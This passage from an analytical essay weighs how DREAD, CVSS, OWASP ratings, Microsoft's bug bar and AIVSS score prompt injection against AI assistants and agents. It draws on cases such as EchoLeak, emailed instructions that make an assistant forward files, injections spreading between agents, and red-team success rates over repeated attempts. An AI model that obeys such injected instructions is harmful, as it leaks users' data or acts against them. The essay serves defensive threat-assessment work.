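Tete never scores affected users or discoverability and computes no total, so the ranking uses only three of DREAD's five factors.

Tete's reasons for the ratings illustrate Shostack's point about consistency, even with a single rater. Tete rates the reproducibility of prompt injection as medium because the attacker has to understand how the model takes its input, but that concerns effort, which belongs under exploitability. Tete also gives the same reason, "common attack vector", for prompt injection's high exploitability and for denial of service's high reproducibility.

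The low ratings for elevation of privilege matter more. Tete rates it low because it may require several vulnerabilities and depends on existing security controls. This is plausible for a chatbot without tools, and the paper dates from early 2024, when fewer applications gave models powerful tools. With an agent, however, an attacker can gain privileges through prompt injection. In the MS-Agent flaw, a malicious document was enough to run commands with the agent's privileges. Tete cites research in which prompt injection leads to SQL injection, but rates tampering and elevation as separate threats.

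If high counts as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1, denial of service gets 9 out of 9, tampering gets 8 and elevation of privilege gets 5, the lowest of the six. A team working down this list would reach Tete's remedy for tampering (input validation and integrity checks) well before the remedy for elevation (giving the application the fewest privileges it needs). That order is wrong for an agent, because restricting privileges limits the harm when an injection gets past validation.

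### Damage

The harm from the same weakness in a language model depends on the model's tools. For the same hidden instruction, reasonable damage ratings might be 3 in the recruiting tool that scores CVs, 8 in an assistant with access to a mailbox and 10 in an agent that can run commands.

The damage rating has always depended on context. LeBlanc pointed out that a crash is serious in a server but barely a vulnerability in Notepad. With agents, that context can change after the team has scored the threat. Connecting a payment tool to the assistant raises the damage rating without changing the model, the prompt or the code that a reviewer would normally inspect. The team therefore has to list the tools that a DREAD score for prompt injection assumes, and has reason to score the threat again when someone adds a tool.

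### Reproducibility

Because a language model's output varies, the reliability of a prompt injection is a probability. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

For GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper alternative to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, takes that percentage from a research blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. It leaves *p* = 2.87%. Cross gives 95.80% for the smaller GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 99.79% for Astra. The formula turns these into the following chances of at least one success:

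| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 2% | 19% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | 25% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.20% | 35% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

DREAD doesn't specify how many attempts to assume when rating reproducibility. An attack on GPT-6 Sol would get a low rating if the attacker had one attempt and a very high rating if they had 100.

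The formula is only a rough guide, because attempts aren't really independent. Developers have published enough figures to check it. They come from tests of Claude Opus, a series of models from the developer Anthropic, and all but the Opus 4.6 test used attacks from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public competitions in attacking AI systems. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results for Opus 4.5, VentureBeat those for Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) those for the two latest models in the table:

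| Model | Success on 1 attempt | Number of attempts | Formula's prediction | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The prediction is too high every time. A likely reason is that the published rates are averages over scenarios of unequal difficulty. Suppose attempts succeed 10% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the other half. The average rate is 5%, so the formula predicts a 99% chance of success within 100 attempts. The true chance, averaged over all the scenarios, is about 50%, because attackers almost always succeed within 100 attempts in the first half and never in the second.

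By the same reasoning, a vendor's average may be badly wrong for any particular application. It doesn't show whether a team's own assistant is among the scenarios where attacks succeed, so testing that assistant would be better evidence.

### Success rates in late 2026

Models have become much harder to inject. OpenAI estimates that attackers succeed against GPT-6 Astra within 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, on 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's competitions. The attacks try to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise systems or move money. In July, Anthropic published figures for a Gray Swan benchmark that put the success rate within 15 attempts at 2.0% for Opus 5 and 16.5% for the best model from another developer.

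Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures aren't directly comparable. Anthropic reports 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts, while OpenAI reports 27.0% for the same model. They may have used different selections of attacks or different settings. A rater therefore can't reliably compare Opus 5's 2.0% with GPT-6 Astra's 8.5%.

Attack success rates also depend on what the model is doing. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, which attackers often compromised through a graphical interface, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. The Decoder reports that attackers failed in all 129 browser test scenarios against Opus 5 when it ran in Anthropic's own software. That result is still statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of such scenarios, and another company's software may lack Anthropic's safeguards.

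These figures go out of date quickly. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6.2 on 17 November, eleven weeks after the one for GPT-6 Astra. Shostack wanted a ranking system whose ratings were unlikely to change once given, and a reproducibility rating tied to a model's version can't meet that standard.

### Adaptive attackers

Participants in Gray Swan's competition wrote the attacks in OpenAI's test by April 2026, months before GPT-6 Astra came out, so they could not tailor them to the model. A real attacker can see which attempts fail and change the wording. This makes later attempts more likely to succeed than earlier ones, so the formula can underestimate the danger.

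Results for Opus 4.8 give some idea of the difference. On the Gray Swan benchmark, 0.5% of single attempts against the model succeeded. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker built with Gray Swan's Shade tool succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with added safeguards. The rate without added safeguards is 14 times the benchmark rate, but the tasks also differed, so adaptation may not account for all of the increase.

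Developers automate this kind of attack. Anthropic has tested its browser agents against an attacker that gets 100 attempts in each environment and combines techniques already known to work. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models while they learned to resist. According to The Decoder, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. In one test it took control of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, changed the prices and cancelled customers' orders.

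OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, which made it highly resistant to them, and used the same approach for GPT-6 Astra. The 99.79% figure comes from automated tests that also use GPT-Red, so it measures resistance to a kind of attacker the model has trained against. If each attempt succeeded 0.21% of the time, the formula would give a 3.1% chance of success within 15 attempts, but the figure on Gray Swan's attacks is 8.5%. These numbers don't contradict each other, because the tests also differ in other ways. Gray Swan's outside test is still the better guide for scoring a threat from strangers.

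There is also good evidence on the other side. Willison describes a challenge in which about 6,000 emailed attempts failed to make an assistant built on Opus 4.6 reveal a secret. The assistant's prompt explicitly forbade it to reveal credentials or send data elsewhere because of anything in an email. Google suspended the account because so many emails were arriving, so an attacker who relies on volume may be cut off before making as many attempts as the formula assumes. Willison concludes that injection has become much harder, but still wouldn't recommend a production system in which a successful injection could cause irreversible damage.

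A rater could therefore defend almost any reproducibility rating for the same threat. A useful anchor for the rating would have to specify the model, the number of attempts and the attacker's skill, for example "the chance that an adaptive attacker succeeds at least once in 100 emails to this assistant".

### Exploitability

LeBlanc's worst case for exploitability was an attack that needs no account and that a script can launch. Prompt injection by email meets both conditions, and the attacker can write it in plain language without knowing how to program. This justifies an exploitability rating of 9 or 10 for attempting the attack.

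Succeeding with a prompt injection is becoming harder. If human testers now fail in most scenarios, the attacker may need an automated tool or a lot of patience. Some attacks must also get past ordinary software defences, as EchoLeak did with Copilot's link filter.

Raters risk counting the same thing twice when they score prompt injection, because exploitability and reproducibility are closely connected. An attacker who can easily try again has a more reliable attack, so easy retries raise both ratings and count twice in the average. LeBlanc, by contrast, considered DREAD's five factors largely independent and thought this was one of its strengths.

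### Affected users

An instruction hidden on a popular web page reaches the assistant of everyone who asks for a summary of the page, whereas an email reaches only one inbox. If 10,000 assistants read the page and each has a 0.21% chance of following the instruction, the attacker can expect about 21 victims. A rater who sees the low success rate might give the attack a 1 for reproducibility, even though the attacker gets 10,000 attempts by planting the instruction once.

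An injection in a single email may spread to other agents. Cross reports that OpenAI's testers, working in simulated environments, found injections that made agents copy the attacker's text into email replies, files and Slack messages, where other agents could read it. The number of people affected then depends on how many agents exchange messages, and the owner of the first inbox may not know how many do.

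A low rating can mislead. Shostack asked whether a flaw that lets an attacker run code matters less in Flight Simulator than in Word, and hoped that the Flight Simulator team was fixing such flaws anyway. When the finance director is an assistant's only user, the threat is serious even though it affects one person.

### Discoverability

LeBlanc described a highly discoverable flaw as one that is publicly known or very similar to one that is. Anyone who has heard of prompt injection will suspect that an assistant that reads email is vulnerable to it, and can check by sending a message. Nearly every application of this kind should therefore get a discoverability rating of 9 or 10.

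A factor that is always near 10 adds about 2 to every score, so it does little to help rank injection threats. It could still vary if the team rated complete attacks rather than the general weakness. Few people would have guessed EchoLeak's route through Microsoft Teams before Aim Labs published it, but a low rating on that basis would have lasted only until publication, which is the Monday-to-Tuesday problem again.

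### Two scores for one email

Take the email that makes an assistant forward files to a stranger, and suppose that the assistant's owner works for a company where everyone uses the same product. Two analysts might rate the threat as follows:

| Factor | Narrow rating | Broad rating | Reason for any difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | 8 | 8 | None: private files leave the company |
| Reproducibility | 5 | 9 | Whether the attacker sends a few emails or keeps trying |
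| Exploitability | 9 | 9 | None: the attacker needs only an email account |
| Affected users | 3 | 8 | One inbox, or every employee with the assistant |
| Discoverability | 9 | 10 | Very well known, or set to 10 by convention |
| **Average** | **6.8** | **8.8** | |

The narrow ratings add up to 34 and the broad ones to 44, which average 6.8 and 8.8 over DREAD's five categories. If the company fixes every threat that averages 7 or more, it would fix this one under the broad ratings but could postpone it under the narrow ones.

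Both analysts can defend their scores. They agree about the harm and the effort the attacker needs, and may have read the same test results. They disagree about whether the threat is a particular email or the weakness that every such email exploits. The ratings for affected users account for half of the two-point gap, and those for reproducibility account for most of the rest.

Written scoring rules could settle this. If the team agreed to rate the weakness across the whole company and to define reproducibility as the chance of success within 100 attempts, the narrow rating would move close to the broad one. The score would still depend on the model. On a scale where 10 means near certainty, the 95% chance the formula gives for GPT-6 Sol supports a reproducibility score of 9, while the 19% for GPT-6 Astra supports a 2. Switching from Sol to Astra would lower the broad score from 8.8 to 7.4,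 even though the assistant could still send the same files.

### Fixing or dropping discoverability

Teams that distrust discoverability can set it to 10 every time, as OpenStack does, or leave it out and average the other four factors. Both remove the guesswork, but they have opposite effects on the narrow score:

| Treatment of discoverability | Narrow score | Broad score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
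| Rated by each analyst | 6.8 | 8.8 | 2.0 |
| Fixed at 10 | 7.0 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| Dropped | 6.25 | 8.5 | 2.25 |

Fixing discoverability at 10 puts the narrow score exactly on the cut-off, so the outcome depends on whether the company wrote "7 or more" or "above 7". Dropping discoverability moves the narrow score further below the cut-off. It also widens the gap between the analysts' scores, because they nearly agreed on discoverability and the factors they disagree on now count for more.

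Threats rank in the same order whether the team fixes discoverability at 10 or drops it, because only the other four ratings can affect the ranking. The scores do change, however. The narrow ratings for those four factors add up to 25, which gives an average of 7.0 with the fixed 10 and 6.25 without it. A team that drops discoverability would therefore have to lower its cut-off from 7 to 6.25 to keep making the same decisions.

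### LeBlanc's alternatives

The email scores differently under LeBlanc's three-level version of DREAD. If ratings of 1 to 3 count as low, 4 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high, both analysts rate damage as high, which gives a base severity of 3 out of 5. The narrow rating has medium reproducibility and few affected users, so the severity stays at 3. The broad rating is high on both, which adds 2 and raises the severity to 5.

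The analysts therefore still differ widely on severity. But exploitability and discoverability are high for both, which adds four levels of priority and puts the email at level 7 on the narrow rating and level 9 on the broad one. On this nine-level scale, Microsoft wouldn't fix a flaw at level 1 and would consider a security bulletin at level 6, while level 9 is a high-priority bulletin. Under either rating, the threat wouldn't wait for the next release. This seems better than the result from averaging, because high damage keeps the narrow rating from falling too low.

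LeBlanc said that Microsoft was not using his version much, and warned against applying it, or any other system, without thinking about the result. His version also relies on a developer being able to release a fix, which for prompt injection would usually mean removing a tool or adding an approval step.

His other suggestion was to stop scoring when talking to managers and write about a paragraph. For the email assistant, it might read:

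A stranger who emails an employee may be able to make the employee's AI assistant send out any file the employee can open. One message will probably fail, but an attacker who keeps trying has a better chance, and everyone in the company has the same assistant. Requiring approval before the assistant sends files to a new address would block most of these attacks but would also slow down some ordinary work.

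This covers the threat, the value at stake and the cost of the fix, and it includes the facts behind both ratings without forcing a choice between them. It would not help a team rank 50 threats, though, so a team with that many still needs some kind of scale.

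## Scoring prompt injection with CVSS and other scales

Microsoft replaced DREAD with its bug bar. Much of the security industry rates software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and the OWASP Risk Rating is also common. All three have written definitions, which Shostack thought DREAD needed. The definitions make a score easier to explain, but analysts still reach very different scores for prompt injection, mostly because they disagree about the boundary between an agent and the systems it acts on. None of the three directly measures how often an attack works.

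### How the two scores work

A CVSS base score describes the lasting features of a flaw, whoever owns the system and whether or not anyone is attacking it. Version 3.1 has eight base metrics:

| Metric | Question | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | From where can the attacker launch the attack? | Network, adjacent network, local, physical |
| Attack complexity | Does success depend on conditions outside the attacker's control? | Low, high |
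| Privileges required | What access does the attacker need beforehand? | None, low, high |
| User interaction | Does anyone other than the attacker have to do something? | None, required |
| Scope | Does the harm reach resources that a different authority controls? | Unchanged, changed |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability (three metrics) | How badly does the attack damage each of them? | None, low, high |

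A fixed formula turns the eight choices into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and 9.0 to 10 are critical.

CVSS leaves out the number of affected users and discoverability, the factor that caused DREAD the most trouble. Its closest equivalent to reproducibility is attack complexity, which can only be rated low or high. An analyst could reasonably choose "high" for most prompt injections, since the attacker can't control how the model responds. But attacks on GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra would then get the same rating, although a single attempt is 20 times as likely to succeed against Luna.

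The OWASP Risk Rating works out likelihood and impact separately, from factors that the analyst rates from 0 to 9. Likelihood is the average of eight. Four describe the attackers (their skill, motive, opportunity and numbers) and four describe the flaw (how easy it is to find and exploit, how widely known it is, and how likely defenders are to notice an attack). Technical impact is the average of four: loss of confidentiality, integrity, availability and accountability, which means the ability to trace the attack to a person. Averages below 3 are low, those from 3 up to 6 are medium, and the rest are high. A grid then gives the severity:

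| | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low likelihood** | Note | Low | Medium |
| **Medium likelihood** | Low | Medium | High |
| **High likelihood** | Medium | High | Critical |

### The same threats on both scales

*LLM in the Middle* scores 52 threats to language-model systems with both methods. For each threat, the researchers imagined a specific attack on a system that lacked the defence needed to stop it. Three of the results are especially relevant to injection:

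| Threat | CVSS 3.1 | OWASP Risk Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation (a crafted prompt overrides the model's safeguards) | 7.6, high | 20.7, high |
| User data exfiltration | 3.1, low | 24.4, high |
| Agent infection (a malicious prompt spreads between agents) | 7.5, high | 51.7, critical |

OWASP's method gives only a label. The researchers added the numbers in the last column by multiplying average likelihood by average impact, so the maximum is 9 × 9 = 81. In STRIDE-AI, the product of likelihood and impact determines the label, but here it doesn't, so the two can conflict. An attack that inhibits a model's capabilities gets 5.75 × 5.75 = 33.1 and the label "medium", while user data exfiltration gets 6.5 × 3.75 = 24.4 and the label "high". The first attack falls just below the threshold of 6 on both averages, while the second exceeds it on likelihood. Sorting by number would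 therefore put these two attacks in the opposite order from sorting by label.

Across all 52 threats, the OWASP method produces six critical ratings and CVSS 3.1 produces none. *LLM in the Middle* points to several differences between the methods. Only CVSS includes scope and whether a user has to act, while only OWASP includes accountability and the attacker's motive. OWASP also has ten levels of impact, compared with three in CVSS.

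User data exfiltration shows how much these differences matter. On CVSS, the researchers rated the attack as complex, dependent on a user's action and causing only a low loss of confidentiality, which gives a score of 3.1. OWASP has no factor for the user's action. The researchers rated the loss of confidentiality 6 out of 9, the loss of accountability 9 out of 9, and the other two impact factors 0. The average impact is 3.75, which is medium. Without accountability it would be 2, which is low, and the threat's overall severity would fall from high to medium. The high severity rating therefore depends on how hard the attacker is to trace, which doesn't affect how much the theft harms the user.

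Both methods rate the harm from agent infection as serious. The CVSS score is only 7.5 because the researchers again rated the attack as highly complex and dependent on user interaction. A version with the same harm, low complexity and no user interaction would score 9.9.

Token wasting, which runs up a victim's bill, is one of the six threats rated critical on the OWASP scale, although its CVSS score is 6.9 (medium). Its OWASP impact average is exactly 6.0, so lowering one impact factor by a point would reduce the rating to high.

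The researchers acknowledge that their scores are subjective interpretations, useful as references rather than exact measurements. The scores leave out the effect on a particular business. The researchers also say they would not expect the analysis to vary significantly given what people know today. That seems optimistic, because changing one CVSS metric can move instruction manipulation from high to critical.

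### Whether an injection changes the scope

The researchers assign instruction manipulation the CVSS vector AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:U/C:L/I:H/A:L. The attack comes over the network, has low complexity, and requires low privileges and no action by another user. Scope is unchanged. The loss of integrity is high, and the losses of confidentiality and availability are low.

The formula gives each option a weight. It first combines the three losses, using 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high:

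1 − (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) = 0.7323

With unchanged scope, the rest of the calculation is:

- Impact = 6.42 × 0.7323 = 4.70
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84
- Score = 4.70 + 2.84 = 7.54, which CVSS rounds up to 7.6

The last four numbers in the exploitability line are the weights for attack vector, complexity, privileges and user interaction. Now suppose the analyst changes only scope:

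- Impact = 7.52 × (0.7323 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.7323 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 5.27
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.68 × 0.85 = 3.11
- Score = 1.08 × (5.27 + 3.11) = 9.05, which CVSS rounds up to 9.1

A changed scope increases the impact, raises the weight for low privileges from 0.62 to 0.68 and multiplies the total by 1.08, so the flaw is rated critical.

A model that acts on another system changes the scope if the two are under separate authorities. CVSS 3.1 defines an authority as something that controls access to a set of resources, such as an operating system or an application with its own accounts. If a prompt injection makes an agent forward files from a company's document store, the flaw is in the agent, but the files belong to a system with its own access rules, which suggests that the scope has changed. CVSS guidance also treats cross-site scripting as a scope change, because a flaw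 in a web site makes code run in a visitor's browser.

On the other hand, the document store enforced its rules correctly, since the agent had permission to read the files. If the same employer manages access to both systems, it is hard to identify a second authority that the attack has crossed into. Treating every tool call as a scope change would also give almost every flaw in an agent the higher score, and the metric would no longer help to rank them.

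A reasonable rule is to leave scope unchanged when the model only produces text, and to mark it as changed when the model acts on a system that controls its own access. *LLM in the Middle* roughly follows this rule. It leaves scope unchanged for jailbreak prompts but marks it as changed for agent infection, running code and prompts that attack a SQL database. By this rule, a score of 7.6 suits a chatbot with no tools, and 9.1 suits an agent that can reach other systems. As with DREAD's damage rating, the team would have to rescore the threat whenever somebody connects a tool.

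CVSS 4.0 removes the scope metric. Analysts instead rate the three losses twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any "subsequent" systems that the attack reaches, as OWASP explains in the guide to its scoring system for agents. This suits agents better because it records where the harm falls, but the analyst still has to decide where one system stops and the next begins.

### Published scores for real flaws

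EchoLeak shows that professional raters disagree about the same metric. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, reproduces the score from Microsoft, which makes Copilot, and the one from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which publishes its own assessments of known flaws:

| Metric | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Integrity | Low | None |
| Confidentiality | High | High |
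| The other five metrics | Same as the NVD | Same as Microsoft |
| **Score** | **9.3, critical** | **7.5, high** |

Scope accounts for 1.1 points of the gap and integrity for the other 0.7. The NVD's integrity rating is easier to defend, since EchoLeak was a data theft. Microsoft may have been counting the change to Copilot's answer, which included an image the employee hadn't asked for.

Both raters chose "none" for user interaction, although the employee had to ask Copilot a question before it would read the attacker's email. If the question counted as interaction, Microsoft's score would fall to 8.2 and the NVD's to 6.5. CVSS 4.0 has a middle option, "passive", for people who take part without realising it. Both raters also rated the attack's complexity as low, although it had to get past an injection filter, a link filter and a browser rule. This rating is easier to justify, because the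 attacker could prepare for all three.

Microsoft also rated EchoLeak on CVSS's optional metrics, noting that exploit code was unproven and that an official fix existed, which reduces the score from 9.3 to 8.1. CISA used Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which uses answers to questions instead of a calculated score. CISA found no known exploitation and judged that attackers could automate the attack. It now lists the technical impact as "total", but OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a history of the record, shows "partial" on the day of publication.

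A third system, EPSS, estimates how likely a flaw is to be exploited in the next 30 days. On 16 November 2026, its estimate for EchoLeak was 7.2%, higher than for about 94% of the flaws it covers. Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers 18 months earlier, so no customer was still running the vulnerable version. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to the danger Copilot's users face now, and may reflect how much attention EchoLeak received.

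Scores for similar flaws also vary widely. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) describes another Copilot flaw. *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) and *CVE-2025-53774* (2025), both from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describe two flaws in Copilot's BizChat feature. PointGuard AI's *Semantic Kernel Lets a Prompt Open a Shell (CVE-2026-25592, CVE-2026-26030)* covers Microsoft's framework for building agents.

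| Flaw | Product | What the attacker gains | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59252 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Information | 9.3, critical |
| CVE-2025-53787 | Microsoft 365 Copilot BizChat | Information | 8.2, high |
| CVE-2025-53774 | Microsoft 365 Copilot BizChat | Information | 6.5, medium |
| CVE-2026-26030 | Semantic Kernel | Ability to run code | 9.8, critical |

The two BizChat flaws have the same one-line description, publication date and weakness class, but their scores differ by 1.7 points. A customer who reads only these entries can't tell why. The entries for all three Copilot flaws mention command injection but not prompt injection, so the flaws may not all work like EchoLeak. EchoLeak's record used the same weakness class until February 2026, when a broader one replaced it.

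The Semantic Kernel flaw scores highest because it lets an attacker run code. According to PointGuard AI, the framework passed text an attacker could control to a function that runs text as code, and one retrieved document was enough to start a program on the agent's computer. Prompt injection was a way to reach the flaw, which was in ordinary software, where CVSS works fairly well and a developer can release a patch.

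### A flaw in a product and a weakness in a model

Each of these scores rates a particular flaw in a particular product. Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak closed one route for getting data out of Copilot, but the model may have kept following instructions in emails. The next critical Copilot flaw in the table above came four months after EchoLeak became public and had the same CVSS ratings.

A model's general susceptibility to injection has no CVE number (the identifier for a published flaw) and no official CVSS score. GPT-6 Sol's failure rate, for instance, summarises many tests of the model, and no single patch would bring it to zero. Westcott (2026), in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*, an article from a security company, writes that methods based on CVEs were not built for scoring agents and language models. An assistant with no published flaws can still be easy to inject, so a team that imports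 its severity scores from a vulnerability database will miss the threat. To include it, the team has to score a hypothetical attack, as *LLM in the Middle* does.

AI companies have begun to develop scales for weaknesses in models, but these cover jailbreaks rather than prompt injection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, is taking comments on a draft scale until 21 December 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that raters score a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four criteria: how much it adds to an attacker's capabilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Anthropic has also published an early draft of a severity framework for jailbreaks.

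In the Forum's draft, the capability gain sets the highest and lowest result that the other ratings can produce. This resembles LeBlanc's repair of DREAD, in which severity starts from damage. The draft would probably give a very low rating to an email that makes an agent forward files, because forwarding files is not a new capability. The Forum advises using standard cybersecurity ratings for jailbreaks that score zero, which for injection means going back to scales such as CVSS.

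### How far raters agree

According to the CVSS documentation, a score should not depend on who assigns it. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) tested this with 196 CVSS users. The researchers first talked to three experienced evaluators to identify flaws and parts of the documentation that might cause trouble, then asked the users to rate common types of flaw. Participants rated several metrics inconsistently, even for well-known flaws such as cross-site scripting.

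In a follow-up survey of 59 participants, 68% gave different severity ratings to flaws they had already rated in the main study. Differences in training or employer don't easily explain this, because the same person gave both ratings. In the main study, 85% considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful. These views are compatible because a team may value a shared vocabulary even when it doesn't trust the exact scores.

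Those were ordinary software flaws that the industry had been rating for years. Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of people rating prompt injection. Raters could well agree less about it, given the open questions about scope and about attacks that work only sometimes, but EchoLeak's two scores are evidence from only one case.

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) examines whether the scales can distinguish between attacks on language models. In the study, three language models used CVSS, DREAD, the OWASP Risk Rating and SSVC to score 56 attacks, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to copy a model. Scores varied little from one type of attack to another.

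The same thing happens when people do the scoring. In *LLM in the Middle*, nine different ways of manipulating a model through its prompts all have a CVSS score of 7.6. The attacks may be about equally severe, but Mansour Bahar and Wazan see the lack of variation as a sign that the scales miss the context that matters for language models. The importance of an agent's tools supports their view. Their results cover both DREAD and its replacements, so they give no reason to think that switching scales would solve this problem.

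### Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems

A bug bar avoids the arithmetic. Microsoft has had a version for machine learning since Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a supplement to its standard bug bar, and Microsoft (2023) announced a fuller classification for AI systems. In the current version, Microsoft rates prompt injection by what it lets an attacker do:

| Result of the injection | Severity |
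|---|---|
| The attacker steals another user's data, or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf, with no user interaction | Critical |
| The same, but the attack needs some interaction, such as one or more clicks | Important |
| The attacker only influences the model's output | No severity rating |

Microsoft handles harmful or misleading output separately, as a content issue that is either in or out of scope for investigation. It doesn't consider extracting a system prompt to be a vulnerability, so Kevin Liu's extraction of Bing Chat's prompt would get no severity rating today.

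The table is easy to apply to most of the four test cases. An email that makes an agent forward files is critical. The biased product summary and the jailbroken chatbot have no severity rating, and the jailbreak is similarly hard to place in a STRIDE category. An instruction planted in an agent's memory is rated by its eventual effect. Analysts don't need to decide whether scope has changed, because the table refers directly to the stolen data or the privileged action.

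The rating also doesn't depend on the model's version, so it comes closer than DREAD to the stable ratings Shostack wanted. In May 2026, as the number of newly discovered flaws rose, Microsoft (2026) wrote that it was not changing its bug bar "at this time".

This simplicity means that very different threats get the same label. For example, an attack on one employee's assistant is rated critical, as is an attack on every assistant in the company. Microsoft says it also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, but it doesn't explain how it would rate an attack that needs no clicks and works once in 1,000 attempts. The table also doesn't specify whether asking Copilot an ordinary question counts as interaction.

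The third row is the most debatable because the attack that misled a finance worker into approving a fraudulent payment would have no severity rating, however much the company lost. This exclusion may be sensible for a vendor deciding which reported flaws in its own products to patch. A bank that uses the assistant should probably add a row for misleading advice that people act on.

### OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System

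OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) instead adds to the arithmetic. The latest version, 0.8, came out on 19 March 2026, according to Ken Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). AIVSS starts from a flaw's CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to ten features of the agent, each of which the analyst scores as 0, 0.5 or 1.

One of OWASP's examples is a prompt injection. An attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running online assistant, which then gives inaccurate results without alerting the systems that monitor it. The CVSS score is 2.1 (low), and the agent's features get these ratings:

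| Feature | What earns a full point | Rating in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live or critical systems without human approval | 0.5 |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools | 0 |
| Language | Natural-language prompts directly drive its tools and plans | 1 |
| Context | Uses broad information about its surroundings to make decisions | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Varies a lot, with weak safeguards | 1 |
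| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1 |
| Persistence | Keeps its memory between sessions | 1 |
| Identity | Can take on other roles while running | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works with many other agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can change its own tools, control flow or code | 1 |
| **Total** | | **6.5** |

The formula fills part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (total / 10) × threat multiplier

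AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. In the example:

- Uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98
- AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1 (high)

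OWASP advises a team that sees such a large uplift to restrict the agent, for instance by reducing its autonomy or shortening its memory, rather than focusing on patching the flaw. This is good advice for prompt injection, which nobody can patch completely, and neither CVSS nor the OWASP Risk Rating leads to it as directly.

The score itself is less convincing. The full point for self-modification requires an agent that can change its tools, control flow or code, but the assistant in the example only updates its own goal. The closest level is 0.5, for an agent that can change only its prompts or settings. Using that level would reduce the total to 6.0 and the final score to 6.7, which is medium. The CVSS part also seems wrong, because OWASP counts the attacker's conversation with the assistant as user interaction, whereas that metric concerns people other than the attacker.

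Even with the original ratings, AIVSS puts this assistant at the bottom of the high band, although it has no tools and the harm is inaccurate answers, which Microsoft's classification would leave unrated. The score is this high because the formula, like DREAD's, gives every factor equal weight, so being hard to trace adds as much as having powerful tools.

AIVSS also pushes most scores towards the top. OWASP scores ten examples, one for each of its core risks:

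| Severity | CVSS 4.0 alone | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | 7 |
| High | 3 | 3 |
| Medium | 3 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 0 |

OWASP tells teams to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, so seven of the ten examples tie for first place. The examples illustrate major risks, which may explain some of the high scores, and a team's own list could be more varied. Still, if an agent has many of the ten features, they will raise nearly every flaw into the top two bands, which doesn't help a team decide what to fix first.

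Strong defences can bring the AIVSS score below the CVSS score, even though OWASP calls the CVSS score a floor, because the mitigation factor applies to the whole sum. In another example, an attacker injects instructions that make an agent infect a company's internal systems. This scores 9.4 under CVSS and 9.9 under AIVSS, but strong defences would reduce the AIVSS score to 6.6. The mitigation factor for strong defences is 0.67, so no flaw can score above 6.7 once a team has claimed them. Some defences may also count twice, since human approval reduces both the autonomy rating and the mitigation factor. OWASP describes the 0.67 as provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their defences work.

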